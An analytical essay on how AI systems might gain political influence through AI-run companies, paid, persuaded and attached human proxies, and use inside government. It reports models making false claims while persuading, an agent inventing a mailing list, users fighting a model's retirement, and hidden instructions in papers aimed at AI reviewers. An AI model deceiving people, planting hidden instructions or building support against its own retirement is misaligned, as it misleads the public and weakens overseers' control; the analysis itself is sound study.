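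The AIC could therefore write to Utah legislators, comment on state rules, hire a human lobbyist and probably give money. Utah doesn't limit company contributions to candidates for state office, so the AIC might be able to give a candidate for governor a sum that it couldn't legally give to a candidate for the U.S. Senate.

The sandbox is a bigger obstacle than Utah's statute. It offers access to the market "in this State", meaning Delaware, and the committee can make agreements with other states' regulators to let participants operate in those states. Without such an agreement, an AIC that sold software in Utah might be acting outside its approved test and give Delaware grounds to suspend it. The restriction may not apply to writing to a Utah senator, since that isn't a sale, and it would disappear if Delaware made AICs permanent.

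Utah could close the gap by requiring a human to approve any political payment by a company active in the state. Its current law wouldn't even require the AIC to tell a candidate that an AI agent had decided to make the payment.

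## People who act for an AI system

Even a company run by an AI agent needs people for some things. It can't vote in most elections or speak at a council meeting, and under Delaware's draft its owner would have to bring its lawsuits. An AI system with no company behind it needs people for nearly everything that must be done in the name of a person or company. It could pay or persuade them. Others might help without being asked, because they have grown attached to it or own it and profit when it does well.

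| Proxy | What the AI system supplies | What the human supplies | What could make the human refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid | Instructions and a fee | Presence, a name, a social media account | The task looks illegal or embarrassing, or the fee is too low |
| Persuaded | Arguments and facts, some of them false | A vote, or a letter from a real constituent | Someone they trust disagrees, or they check the facts |
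| Attached | Companionship, or a way of working they rely on | Sincere public pressure and a customer's money | They lose interest or find a replacement they like |
| Owner or developer | Revenue, and a product worth defending | Legal status, campaign money, access to officials | The system costs more than it earns, or threatens the business |

### Would they have done it anyway?

The term "human proxy" can cover a lot of ordinary software use. The system matters most when, without it, the person would not have acted or would have asked for something different. Someone who would have acted and made the same request anyway is only using a tool.

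Dunmore's finance director was mostly a tool user. The hardware chain already opposed the bill on workers' schedules, and she would probably have phoned the same aides anyway, with an exemption she had drafted herself. But she was more than a tool user on one clause, the definition that spared scheduling software from an audit. She wouldn't have asked for it, because she didn't know it was there. The hardware shop owner, by contrast, would never have commented on the federal rule, though she would have wanted the same changes if she had read about it in a trade newsletter.

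A newsletter could have prompted her comment just as well, so a "no" on this test shows only that the system made a difference, possibly a good one. It doesn't show whose aim she served. If a union official tells an AI agent to find speakers for a hearing, the speakers come because of the agent but serve the official's aim.

The test depends on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe for a single person. Researchers can estimate it for a group by randomly choosing who talks to the system. Among the cases below, only the persuasion experiments use this method.

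### People whom AI agents pay

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise errands and pay people to run them. In December it claimed to have more than 787,000 profiles and offered to put a customer's sign on a busy street corner. Its front page did not list the number of completed jobs.

Most of the verified evidence concerns the job listings. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 listings visible on 20 February. Of these, 99 came through channels built for software rather than through the ordinary web page. One account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds, which is too fast for a person to have typed each one, though a person could have posted them with a script.

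For *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) searched the site again on 31 May and found 779 listings that advertised a task. Only 72 labelled the customer as an agent or a bot, and those came from 20 display names. Users or the platforms supply these labels, so they are weak evidence. In February, all 99 listings posted through software channels had been labelled "human". A worker therefore can't easily find out who the customer is, or whether it is a person.

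Probably not many people have been paid. Of the 37 listings marked "completed" in February, 35 showed that nobody had filled the position. One of the two researchers followed an Instagram page as a listing required, sent a screenshot as proof, and received neither an acceptance nor payment. By the end of May, 404 of YeckehZaare's 779 listings were marked "cancelled". WIRED reporter Reece Rogers offered his time for $5 an hour and earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*.

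Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026) gives a harsher account, retelling an investigation by the German newspaper Die Zeit. A researcher downloaded the site's unprotected data and found no completed bookings and more than 400,000 duplicates among the 500,000 profiles. Artificial Studio sells AI design tools and uses the story to promote them, but its account fits the other evidence from February. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, recommends replication on other platforms before anyone generalises. Replication may be slow, because YeckehZaare found only one listing on one rival site and none on another.

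The abuses that Mehta and Deshkumar catalogued had little to do with politics. The nearest examples were five listings that tried to buy follows and comments on social media, in one case from 500 people at $1 each, and seven that an automated system posted to have workers phone a public library and report what they were told.

Posting a political task would be easy, though. At the February median of $25 a worker, thirty speakers for a city council hearing would cost $750, although people facing a three-hour wait might ask for more. Hired residents could also meet a requirement to attend in person, which subsidiaries could not. Hiring people is harder in other channels, since it is a federal crime to pay someone for their vote in a congressional election or to give to a candidate in another person's name.

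Workers can refuse to help with a plan only if they know about it. Rogers hesitated over an offer of $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic for an AI start-up. He was put off when the agent sent him ten messages within 24 hours and emailed him too. But an agent could divide a task into parts so small that no worker has a reason to hesitate. In JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a lawyer imagines an agent that tracks somebody's movements by paying one worker to note when the person leaves a building, another to photograph an address and a third to record which car is parked outside. An agent could put pressure on a city councillor in the same way, giving each worker an errand that seems harmless.

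The same lawyer asks who the other party to the contract is, since an AI agent can't be one. It might be the agent's developer, the company whose account the agent uses, or the platform. This problem doesn't arise with Luna, the agent that manages Andon Market, because Andon Labs, the company behind the experiment, formally employs the two full-time workers Luna hired and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026). If Luna told them to hand out leaflets against a local business tax, they could complain to people at Andon Labs.

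For paid proxies, the answer to the test will nearly always be "no", because people don't usually spend an afternoon holding a stranger's sign without pay. The evidence can't establish whether a person or an AI system wanted the sign held. heise online's *Rent a human* notes that people write some of the site's requests themselves, and a listing posted through software may still follow a human's instructions exactly.

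### People whom chatbots persuade

A person paid to act for an AI system stops when the payments end, but someone persuaded by an argument may continue. A persuaded person can also cast a sincere vote for the system's position, whereas paying people for their votes is illegal.

Two large sets of experiments appeared in *Nature* and *Science* on the same day in December 2025. In the *Nature* paper (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025, *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*), people talked to an AI model that was randomly assigned to argue for one of the two leading candidates in an upcoming election. The experiments took place before the 2024 presidential election in the United States and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

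More than 2,000 people took part in the American experiment. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale after about six minutes with a model that favoured her. Lin and colleagues report that the effects they measured were larger than those of typical video advertisements. According to a summary of their paper, roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later. If that held for likely Trump voters, about 1.3 of the 3.9 points would have lasted.

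A shift of 3.9 points on a 100-point scale changes very few people's votes. Someone whose rating of Harris rises from 20 to 24 still votes for Trump. The shift matters for people near the middle of the scale, who can decide a close election.

The much larger *Science* paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), examined what makes a chatbot persuasive. It tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues, then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51%, and better prompts raised it by up to 27%. These are relative gains, so a 51% increase would turn a shift of six points into one of about nine. Model size had a smaller effect, which *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts at about 1.6 percentage points for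 every tenfold increase in computing power.

Tailoring the message to the individual also mattered less than training and prompts. This is some evidence against Schneier and Sanders's picture of a system that wins over legislators by sending each one a tailored message, though legislators have interests that members of the public don't. The persuasive models worked mainly by supplying a lot of information.

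The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. David Rand, an author of both papers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". A more likely explanation is that a model under pressure to produce more facts starts to use inaccurate ones. In the *Nature* experiments, models made more false claims when they argued for right-wing candidates. In a comment quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Vargiu and Nai point out that telling a model to stick to the truth didn't prevent this.

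*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) later compared AI with ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive than the experts. The comparison covers only typed conversation, so a champion who could be seen and heard might still do better. But a campaign can use a chatbot to talk to every undecided voter on the same evening, which it can't do with debating champions.

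Real conversations differ from these experiments in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which may have put them on their guard. They had also agreed to take part, whereas a voter who dislikes what a chatbot is telling her can close the window and ask someone else. Finally, the experiments measured attitudes and voting intentions, and it takes more to get someone to write to a senator or attend a hearing.

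These experiments come closest to meeting the test. Because the researchers randomly assigned what each person heard, the difference between the groups shows that some people would have held another view without the conversation, though not which people. The models also had no political aim of their own, since the researchers told them which side to take. A campaign that used the same method would gain proxies for itself rather than for the AI system.

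Nobody has tested whether an AI system can persuade people to support a political aim that it chose itself. The closest case is small and nonpolitical. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes its 2025 experiment in which four AI agents chose the goal of writing a story and celebrating it with 100 people. On 18 June, 23 people gathered in a San Francisco park to hear the story, according to AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event*. The agents had made the slides and the invitation form and recruited a host. They had also spent four days looking for a mailing list of 93 people that one of them had invented, and the organisers had to tell them to stop looking for a venue and pick a park.

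The day before the event, Schiavo volunteered to help after seeing it on social media. Schiavo's *PRIMARY HOPE* gives the main reason as curiosity about what would happen. There would have been no event without the agents, so the answer to the test is a clear "no". But the agents didn't have to persuade Schiavo. Curiosity will probably bring in fewer volunteers once invitations from AI agents stop being a novelty, and reading a story aloud in a park is a much smaller favour than testifying against a bill.

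### People attached to a model

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default model in ChatGPT with GPT-5, which many users found less warm. They protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users. The protest kept the model available for about six more months, until OpenAI retired it in February 2026. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which gives this timeline, describes users who called GPT-4o a companion or a substitute for a therapist and who called its successors "cold" and "soulless".

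*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts and found signs of an emotional bond with the model in 402 of them, or 27%. Other users had built their work around the model's habits and lost the model without notice. One called this "a huge blow to business". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English speakers, includes a comment from a Japanese user who wrote of crying all morning and asked to be allowed to choose the earlier model again.

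The movement also became organised. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,000 posts by theme and put 6,262 under collective action and another 5,566 under user rights and AI governance, together about a fifth of the total. These people were addressing a company, which could refuse them. But they also have votes, and if a legislature took up a bill to guarantee access to old models, its supporters would already know one another. A legislator's aide couldn't dismiss their letters as fake, as one might have dismissed some of the emails to the Los Angeles air board.

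Applied literally, the test isn't useful here. Nobody would have campaigned to keep GPT-4o if it had never existed, but the same is true of a cancelled television series, so the test can't distinguish users the model recruited from ordinary fans. A more useful question is whether the model shaped the demand, for example by telling users that it was afraid of deletion, suggesting the campaign or drafting their posts. Researchers can't determine this from public posts and would need the private conversations that came before them.

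A model might also gain defenders without mentioning its own survival. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who treats users' attachment to a model as a safety concern in itself, because a model trained to respond to people's feelings can lead them to oppose its retirement. This seems largely right. A company that trains a chatbot to be pleasant will get customers who fight to keep it, whether or not anyone intended that, and their opposition could delay the withdrawal of a model with a dangerous flaw.

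Seth Brunell went further than most by suing OpenAI in Vermont as the guardian of four such entities. It isn't clear whether he came to believe in them on his own or the software encouraged him.

People like this are probably the least likely to refuse, since they act unpaid and out of conviction. But their loyalty is to one model. The #keep4o users disliked GPT-5, even though it came from the same company and took over the same conversations. A newer system would have to earn their loyalty before they would help it with a tax bill.

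### Owners and developers

AI companies and their executives spent heavily on the 2026 elections. They were exercising their own influence, and there is no sign that a model asked for the money or chose who received it. The spending is relevant here because the same laws can benefit both a developer and its AI systems.

The money came from two opposing camps. Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants rapid AI development and lighter regulation, got most of its funding from OpenAI president Greg Brockman, investor Joe Lonsdale and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (Axios, *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season*, 2026). The super PAC and its affiliated groups raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 (NOTUS, 2026). On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety and has ties to three super PACs (Axios,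 *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026).

By the end of June, the two largest AI committees had spent at least $44 million on 40 candidates for Congress, and the groups had raised more than $200 million, according to CNBC (2026). WYSU (2026) reported that Leading the Future had also funded a committee backing Byron Donalds, a Republican, for governor of Florida, where AI regulation was in dispute. At that point the safety camp had spent nearly $28 million and its rivals $22 million. Fortune (2026) concluded that the companies were getting very little in return across 35 elections. The two camps had directly opposed each other in only one race, the primary in New York's 12th congressional district.

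Leading the Future had started well. In March, candidates it had backed with $500,000 to $750,000 each won Republican primaries in Texas and North Carolina. One also had Donald Trump's endorsement, so it is hard to tell how much the money helped.

White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains why such victories can mislead. The cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, but its candidate had been the favourite in 74 of them. Its candidates won 10 of 18 competitive races. White puts total spending by crypto and AI super PACs at $250 million, with about $170 million from crypto and the remaining $80 million or so from AI. Most of the money the two industries spent in competitive races backed losing candidates.

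*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the AI groups had changed tactics by late October, facing a backlash from both parties' voters. Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported still lost in November, and the super PACs' largest general election bet failed in South Carolina, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First, a rival group, called the result "a crushing blow". *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) points to voters' anger about data centres.

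None of this proves that the money was useless. Republicans lost all over the country, and some of these candidates would have lost with any amount of support. Money can also work without winning elections. White argues that much of the crypto committees' power in Congress came from members' fear of them. A member who expects $10 million in hostile advertisements may drop a bill before anyone spends a dollar, although that threat is less frightening after November.

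By this test, the donors appear to be pursuing their own interests. Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz have invested in the AI industry and would very likely want light regulation for it even without any influence from a model. It is also hard to see a common AI interest at work, because if the companies' models did influence the donations, they moved the two camps' money in opposite directions.

Still, an AI system that wanted fewer restrictions would have gained from a victory for Leading the Future without doing anything. A developer is an unusual proxy because nobody has to recruit it. It also has more power to refuse than any other proxy. OpenAI retired GPT-4o while some of its customers begged it not to, and it can retrain or switch off any of its systems whose aims conflict with its business. The owner of a company managed by an AI agent has similar power, but only if the owner monitors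 the agent.

The evidence doesn't show whether an AI system advised the people involved. Somebody at OpenAI, Anthropic or one of the committees may have asked a model which candidates to support, or what to say about them, and followed the answer. Campaign finance reports wouldn't show this, because they list donors and payments but not who or what suggested the payments.

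## AI inside government

An AI system that officials already use can influence their work directly, while comments, lawsuits and lobbying letters have to reach government from outside. An official asks the system a question, and the answer ends up in a briefing, a draft or a decision. The Supreme Court held in *Knight* that officials may consult whomever they please, and no rule on standing, lobbying registration or personhood applies to the conversation.

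### From a problem to a rule

The federal rule on workers' schedules would give an AI system several chances to shape the outcome before anyone signed it.

| Stage | What an official might ask for | What the official might not notice |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the problem | Patterns in complaints from shop workers | Workers who never complain are missing |
| Costing options | Several ways to regulate, with a price for each | A workable option isn't on the list |
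| Drafting | The rule and the explanation that goes with it | A definition that nobody requested |
| Reading comments | The main themes, with examples | A serious objection is in the wrong pile |
| Briefing the agency head | Two pages that sum up two hundred | A shaky estimate has become a firm number |
| Answering the public | Replies to letters | A reply describes the policy in terms nobody approved |

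A bill follows a similar path, with legislators' aides asking most of the questions.

The costing stage may matter most. If the agency head sees only two weeks' notice, one week's notice and no rule at all, she is unlikely to think of exempting shops with fewer than five employees. She makes a free choice, but from somebody else's list. (Political scientists call power over that list agenda control.)

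### What governments already do

Sorting public comments is the best-tested use of AI inside government. In May 2025 the British government published results from the first live use of Consult, a tool built by its own AI team, on about 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. Consult suggested themes and matched each response to them, and officials checked the matches. It scored 0.76 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines the share of its labels that were correct with the share of the correct labels that it found. The government called the results nearly identical to those of officials, which seems generous, although human readers also disagree about how to classify unclear responses.

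Later that year, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the work. If that figure is their combined time, they averaged about a second and a half per response, which is too little to have reread them all.

An average accuracy score is a poor measure of how well software handles the few comments that matter in court. Suppose an agency's software files a hardware shop owner's payroll records under "cost to small business" with 2,000 short complaints. The label is correct, so an accuracy test would count it as a success. But if staff read only the summary of that theme, they won't learn that she sent evidence against the agency's estimate, and a court could strike down the rule because the agency failed to answer her.

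Commenters may also start tailoring their comments to the software. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers containing hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise them. Someone could hide similar instructions in a PDF attached to a comment, and the agency would have to screen for them.

The US Department of Transportation also planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini and had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule, ProPublica reported in January 2026. At a demonstration the month before, a presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90% of the writing, though one employee recalled that the sample lacked the actual text of the regulation. The department's general counsel told colleagues that rules needed to be good enough, not perfect. That standard is too low for the department's rules on aircraft and gas pipelines, though it is fair for minor changes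 such as updating the address on a form.

At the Department of Veterans Affairs, an engineer from the Trump administration's cost-cutting team used AI in 2025 to pick out contracts to cancel. The tool read only the first few pages of each contract and got the value of many badly wrong, in some cases reporting $34 million for a contract worth $35,000. ProPublica found that the tool had flagged more than 2,000 contracts and that the department had since cancelled at least two dozen of those. The engineer said that nobody should simply do what his code recommended. It isn't clear how many of the contracts were cancelled because the tool had flagged them.

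Legislators use chatbots more informally. In October 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters that ChatGPT had written. Its sponsor, Ramiro Rosário, told his colleagues this only after it became law. His request was 49 words long, and the chatbot's draft included provisions he had not requested, including a 30-day deadline for the city to replace a meter. The US House of Representatives barred its staff from using Microsoft's Copilot in March 2024 over fears of data leaks, then announced in September 2025 that up to 6,000 staff would get it.

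Sweden's prime minister at the time, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion. The AI researcher Virginia Dignum objected that "we didn't vote for ChatGPT". His human advisers were also unelected, but a journalist can find out who they are and whom they used to work for. The public does occasionally see what a politician asked a chatbot. In March 2025 New Scientist used a records request to get a British technology secretary's ChatGPT history, which included a question about why small businesses were slow to adopt AI.

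### Albania's AI minister

Albania went furthest in publicly giving AI a role in government. Its government launched Diella, a chatbot on its services website, in January 2025. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a cabinet minister that would make public contracts "100% incorruptible". He played parliament a video in which Diella's avatar, a woman in folk costume, said, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional."

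Diella was not legally a minister. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the president's decree appointing the 16-member cabinet left Diella out and made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". Under the constitution, cabinet members must be natural persons. When reporters asked whether the arrangement was constitutional, the president did not call Diella's role a ministerial post, according to CP24's *Albania’s leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025).

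There is also no public evidence that the software has decided anything. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, called it "just a chatbot" in October 2025 and still saw no sign of an autonomous decision-maker in February 2026. That month, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reported that the actor Anila Bisha was suing over the use of her face for the avatar. She says she licensed her image and voice for a website assistant, not a minister, and is seeking €1 million. The government denies misusing her likeness.

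Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging contracts for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Diella's own development is not among the suspect contracts. But whoever maintains software that screens bids can change how it screens them, so replacing a corruptible official with software moves the opportunity for corruption to its maintainers.

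By September 2026 Rama was describing Diella more modestly. He told the UN General Assembly that no machine has democratic legitimacy and that every public decision needs a legal mandate, a human institution and a person who can be called to answer for it, as Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports. In November he presented a new government purchasing system in which AI will analyse risks and prepare paperwork. Diella will manage a virtual file on each business so that bidders no longer have to collect documents, according to *Rama për modelin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026). 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026) reports that a second assistant, Gjoni, will join Diella.

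These clerical jobs could give the software more influence than the title did. Diella's file on a builder might wrongly show an unpaid tax bill, or the risk analysis might rate a rival's bid as safe when officials examine only the bids it rates as risky. Either could determine who builds a road, even though an official signs the contract.

### Whether people follow the advice

Experiments suggest that people often follow wrong advice from an AI system, though perhaps no more often than they follow wrong advice from a human expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants made a hypothetical decision after seeing a prediction, attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert, that other evidence contradicted. They didn't defer to the algorithm more than to the expert. The civil servants may have been unusually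 wary because of a recent scandal in which risk-scoring software helped the Dutch tax authority wrongly accuse thousands of families of benefit fraud.

That comparison can't show whether people trust both kinds of adviser too much. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested this more directly by asking 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

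Policy work is more like consulting than reading medical scans. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, cite a field experiment with more than 750 management consultants. With GPT-4's help, consultants finished 12.2% more tasks and their work was over 40% higher in quality. The experiment also included a business problem that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. Consultants working without GPT-4 solved it about 84% of the time, compared with 60 to 70% for those using it. The consultants had no easy way to tell this problem from the ones where GPT-4 helped.

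An AI system can also influence people while they write. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some of them had an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest sentences favouring one side. These people argued for that side more often, and their own opinions shifted towards it in a survey afterwards. An aide who asks for a neutral first draft could be affected in the same way without asking for advice.

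But officials also sometimes ignore good advice. Bullock and colleagues describe a government fraud-detection model that identified fake companies. Inspectors went out and confirmed that the companies didn't exist, but the tax department was still slow and inconsistent because it had no clear procedure for acting on the model's results.

Most of these experiments used models that are now years old, or advice that researchers made up. Current models make fewer mistakes, which should lead to better decisions on average. But the remaining mistakes are harder to catch, because an aide who has checked two hundred summaries without finding an error will probably not check the next one very carefully.

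### One model in many offices

Suppose that a hundred legislative offices each need a summary of the same bill, and that any summary has a 10% chance of leaving out the strongest objection. If a hundred aides write the summaries independently, about ten offices will miss the objection, and someone from the other ninety will raise it in the debate. If all the offices instead use one model that makes the same mistake everywhere, there is a 10% chance that every office misses the objection. The average error rate is the same in both cases, but when the shared model errs, no office is left to correct the others.

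The truth is somewhere between these cases, because aides ask different questions but also copy one another's mistakes. Using several models helps less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

Models can also share political leanings, such as the tilt away from labour unions that Spangher and colleagues found in most models' comments. A slight lean in one aide's briefing makes little difference, because another aide may lean the other way, but the same lean in every briefing on a labour bill could shift what legislators regard as the reasonable middle. Nobody would have lobbied them, and the developer might not know about the lean.

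One advantage of legislative offices using the same model is that researchers can test it on thousands of bills, measure its bias and publish the result, which they could never do with thousands of aides. The developer can then correct the bias in every office at once. This power should also worry legislators, because the developer could change how every office's summaries describe a bill to regulate AI.

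### Why exclusions don't reach this route

Utah's ban on AI personhood would not stop a state agency from having an AI system write a rule, explain it and summarise the public comments. The agency adopts the rule, so nobody has to recognise the system as a person. Tennessee's definition of "person" doesn't restrict what officials may use either. Albania's requirement that ministers be natural persons is stronger because it is in effect a role clause, which limits who can hold an office. It kept the AI system Diella out of the cabinet, but it doesn't stop ministers from consulting AI systems.

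Most of the law that applies here is older than AI. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court held that an agency can't hand its decisions to outsiders unless Congress has allowed it. The agency may take their advice but must make the final decision itself. An agency that automatically adopted whatever an AI system produced would very likely break this rule. It is much harder to say how closely an official must review the system's output before the decision counts as her own.

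The Supreme Court faced a version of that problem in the 1930s, when livestock traders complained that the Secretary of Agriculture had set their maximum rates without considering the evidence. The Court ruled in *Morgan v. United States* (1936) that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that the official who makes the decision must consider the evidence, though subordinates could sift and analyse it first. When the same dispute returned in 1941, the Court disapproved of questioning the Secretary about how he had reached his decision, so courts will rarely ask officials whether they considered the evidence.

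Courts examine the reasons an agency gives, which catches some AI errors, such as an explanation that cites a nonexistent study or fails to address a significant comment. But a language model can write a clear, well-sourced justification for nearly any option. If the explanation holds up, the rule will survive even if the official who signed it read no more than the first page. Legislators don't have to give reasons. Porto Alegre's ordinance was valid because the council had voted for it.

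Decisions about individuals get somewhat more protection. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* recounts a failed 2016 challenge in Wisconsin to COMPAS, commercial software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The state's supreme court let judges use the score in sentencing, but not as the deciding factor, and required a written warning about its limits. European law puts more weight on who actually made the decision. It restricts decisions about people based solely on automated processing, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank therefore can't avoid the rule by having an employee approve what the score recommends. American administrative law has no close equivalent for checking whether the people who sign regulations actually decided what is in them.

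An official's signature on an AI-written rule is useful because it gives voters or a legislature someone to blame, but it is not enough on its own. An agency head who signs such a rule risks little more than seeing a court overturn it, perhaps after she has left office, whereas a lawyer who signs a careless court filing risks a fine.

The Stimson Center proposes that an identifiable person review life-altering AI decisions and document the reasons for approving or rejecting them. This would be an improvement, but the reviewer could ask the same AI system to write the reasons. A record of what reviewers reject would be more informative than their written reasons. If an official has approved 500 recommendations in a row, either the system is extremely accurate or the official has stopped reading them, and a few planted errors would show which. Reviewers also need enough time and access to the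 original documents as well as the summary.

### The dispute over handing over decisions

In November 2026 the leaders of the main AI companies argued publicly over whether people should keep making such decisions. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She attributed this to unnamed people familiar with internal discussions.

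The argument for doing so starts with self-driving cars. Once statistics show that software drives more safely than people, requiring human drivers leads to more deaths, and proponents think the same will apply to other decisions. Mills cites a February interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that people would want AI to take over decisions where lives are at stake. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources. But he has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

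Other executives rejected the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Critics fear that each reasonable transfer of decisions to AI will make the next one easier, until people can no longer take the decisions back.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. Castro (2026), in Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports his argument that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that a society shouldn't give up self-determination for efficiency, just as it shouldn't accept an autocrat who decides faster. He distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task from start to finish, such as driving a car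 or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of using phrases like "human control and agency" for commercial and political positioning while they built much the same products. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with Amodei. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

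Letting software drive a car isn't surrendering free will, and the rivals do sell systems that take over more and more work. But distributing a society's resources is governing by any ordinary definition, so the critics had reason to ask what he meant.

Amodei's distinction is clear for a car but much less clear inside a government, because governing consists largely of tasks. Estimating what a rule will cost, drafting it, summarising the objections and answering them are all tasks. An agency could hand these to AI one at a time until officials only signed the rule, without ever deciding to let AI govern. Castro also quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose greatest fear is that people will stop understanding finance, politics and science. An agency head who couldn't explain her own rule without the system that wrote it would already have lost some of that understanding.

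Refusing to use AI also carries risks for governments. Bullock and colleagues warn that advanced AI could make states despotic through surveillance, or leave them too weak to govern if private actors had better AI. For example, an agency that read ten thousand AI-written technical comments by hand would be at a disadvantage to the private actors who submitted them.

The analogy with cars works for some of the agency's tasks. The agency could compare an AI system's cost estimates with what shops later paid, and rely on the system more if its estimates were more accurate than those of the agency's economists. But a record of accurate estimates could not establish how much a shop owner's higher payroll should count against a worker's free evening.

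## Rules on control, disclosure and identity

Laws on AI personhood define the legal status of AI systems. A government could instead regulate how people use these systems in politics. It could require a human to control each system, require senders to disclose when AI wrote a message, make users prove that they are distinct human beings, or limit how many messages anyone may send.

The table applies these rules to three cases: the hardware shop owner's AI-drafted comment, an email that the agent running Dunmore's Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC) sends to a senator without anyone at Dunmore reading it, and five hundred synthetic voices phoning a council meeting.

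| Rule | Shop owner's comment | The AIC's email | Synthetic callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Passes | Depends on what "control" means | Pass if their organiser can switch them off |
| Disclosure | May need a label, although she signed it | Needs a label | Need a label, which a dishonest organiser would leave out |
| Proof of a distinct human | Passes | Stops until a person sends it | One call gets through |
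| Volume limit | Passes | Passes until the company reaches its limit | Nearly all stop, if the council can tell that they share an organiser |

### A human in control

Hoel and Aguirre recommend that natural persons control AI systems. They also want AI systems to be registered and their decisions to be readable by a human in court, so that nobody can use a system to avoid liability. In the shorter essay, Hoel would limit rights to human beings and their organisations, "which can include AI". Dunmore could presumably keep its AI system under these rules, but a company with no human in it would break them.

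A control rule would cover every channel because it applies to the system regardless of what the system sends. But control is hard to define. If the rule only requires that a human be able to switch the system off, Dunmore complies without reading any emails. If it requires a human to approve each message, an employee can click "approve" two hundred times an hour, which leaves little time to read them.

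*Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes a British parliamentary committee on the same problem in automated decisions: "The mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers must be allowed to act on their own judgement and be able to do so in the time they have. At Dunmore, an employee would need to see the email before it goes out, have time to read it and have the authority to stop it without asking the sales department. Approval records would let an inspector check some of this.

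A register could deal with agents that have no owner. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes one that would reject any agent whose ownership is unclear. A registered agent would lose its authority if its credential expired or it went too long without checking in, and every participating system would then refuse it. The design ties each agent to a legal person, which can be a company, so two companies that own each other might satisfy it. A rule about natural persons would therefore have to trace ownership back to a human being. The United States began collecting information about the human owners of most small companies in 2024, but the Treasury exempted American companies in 2025.

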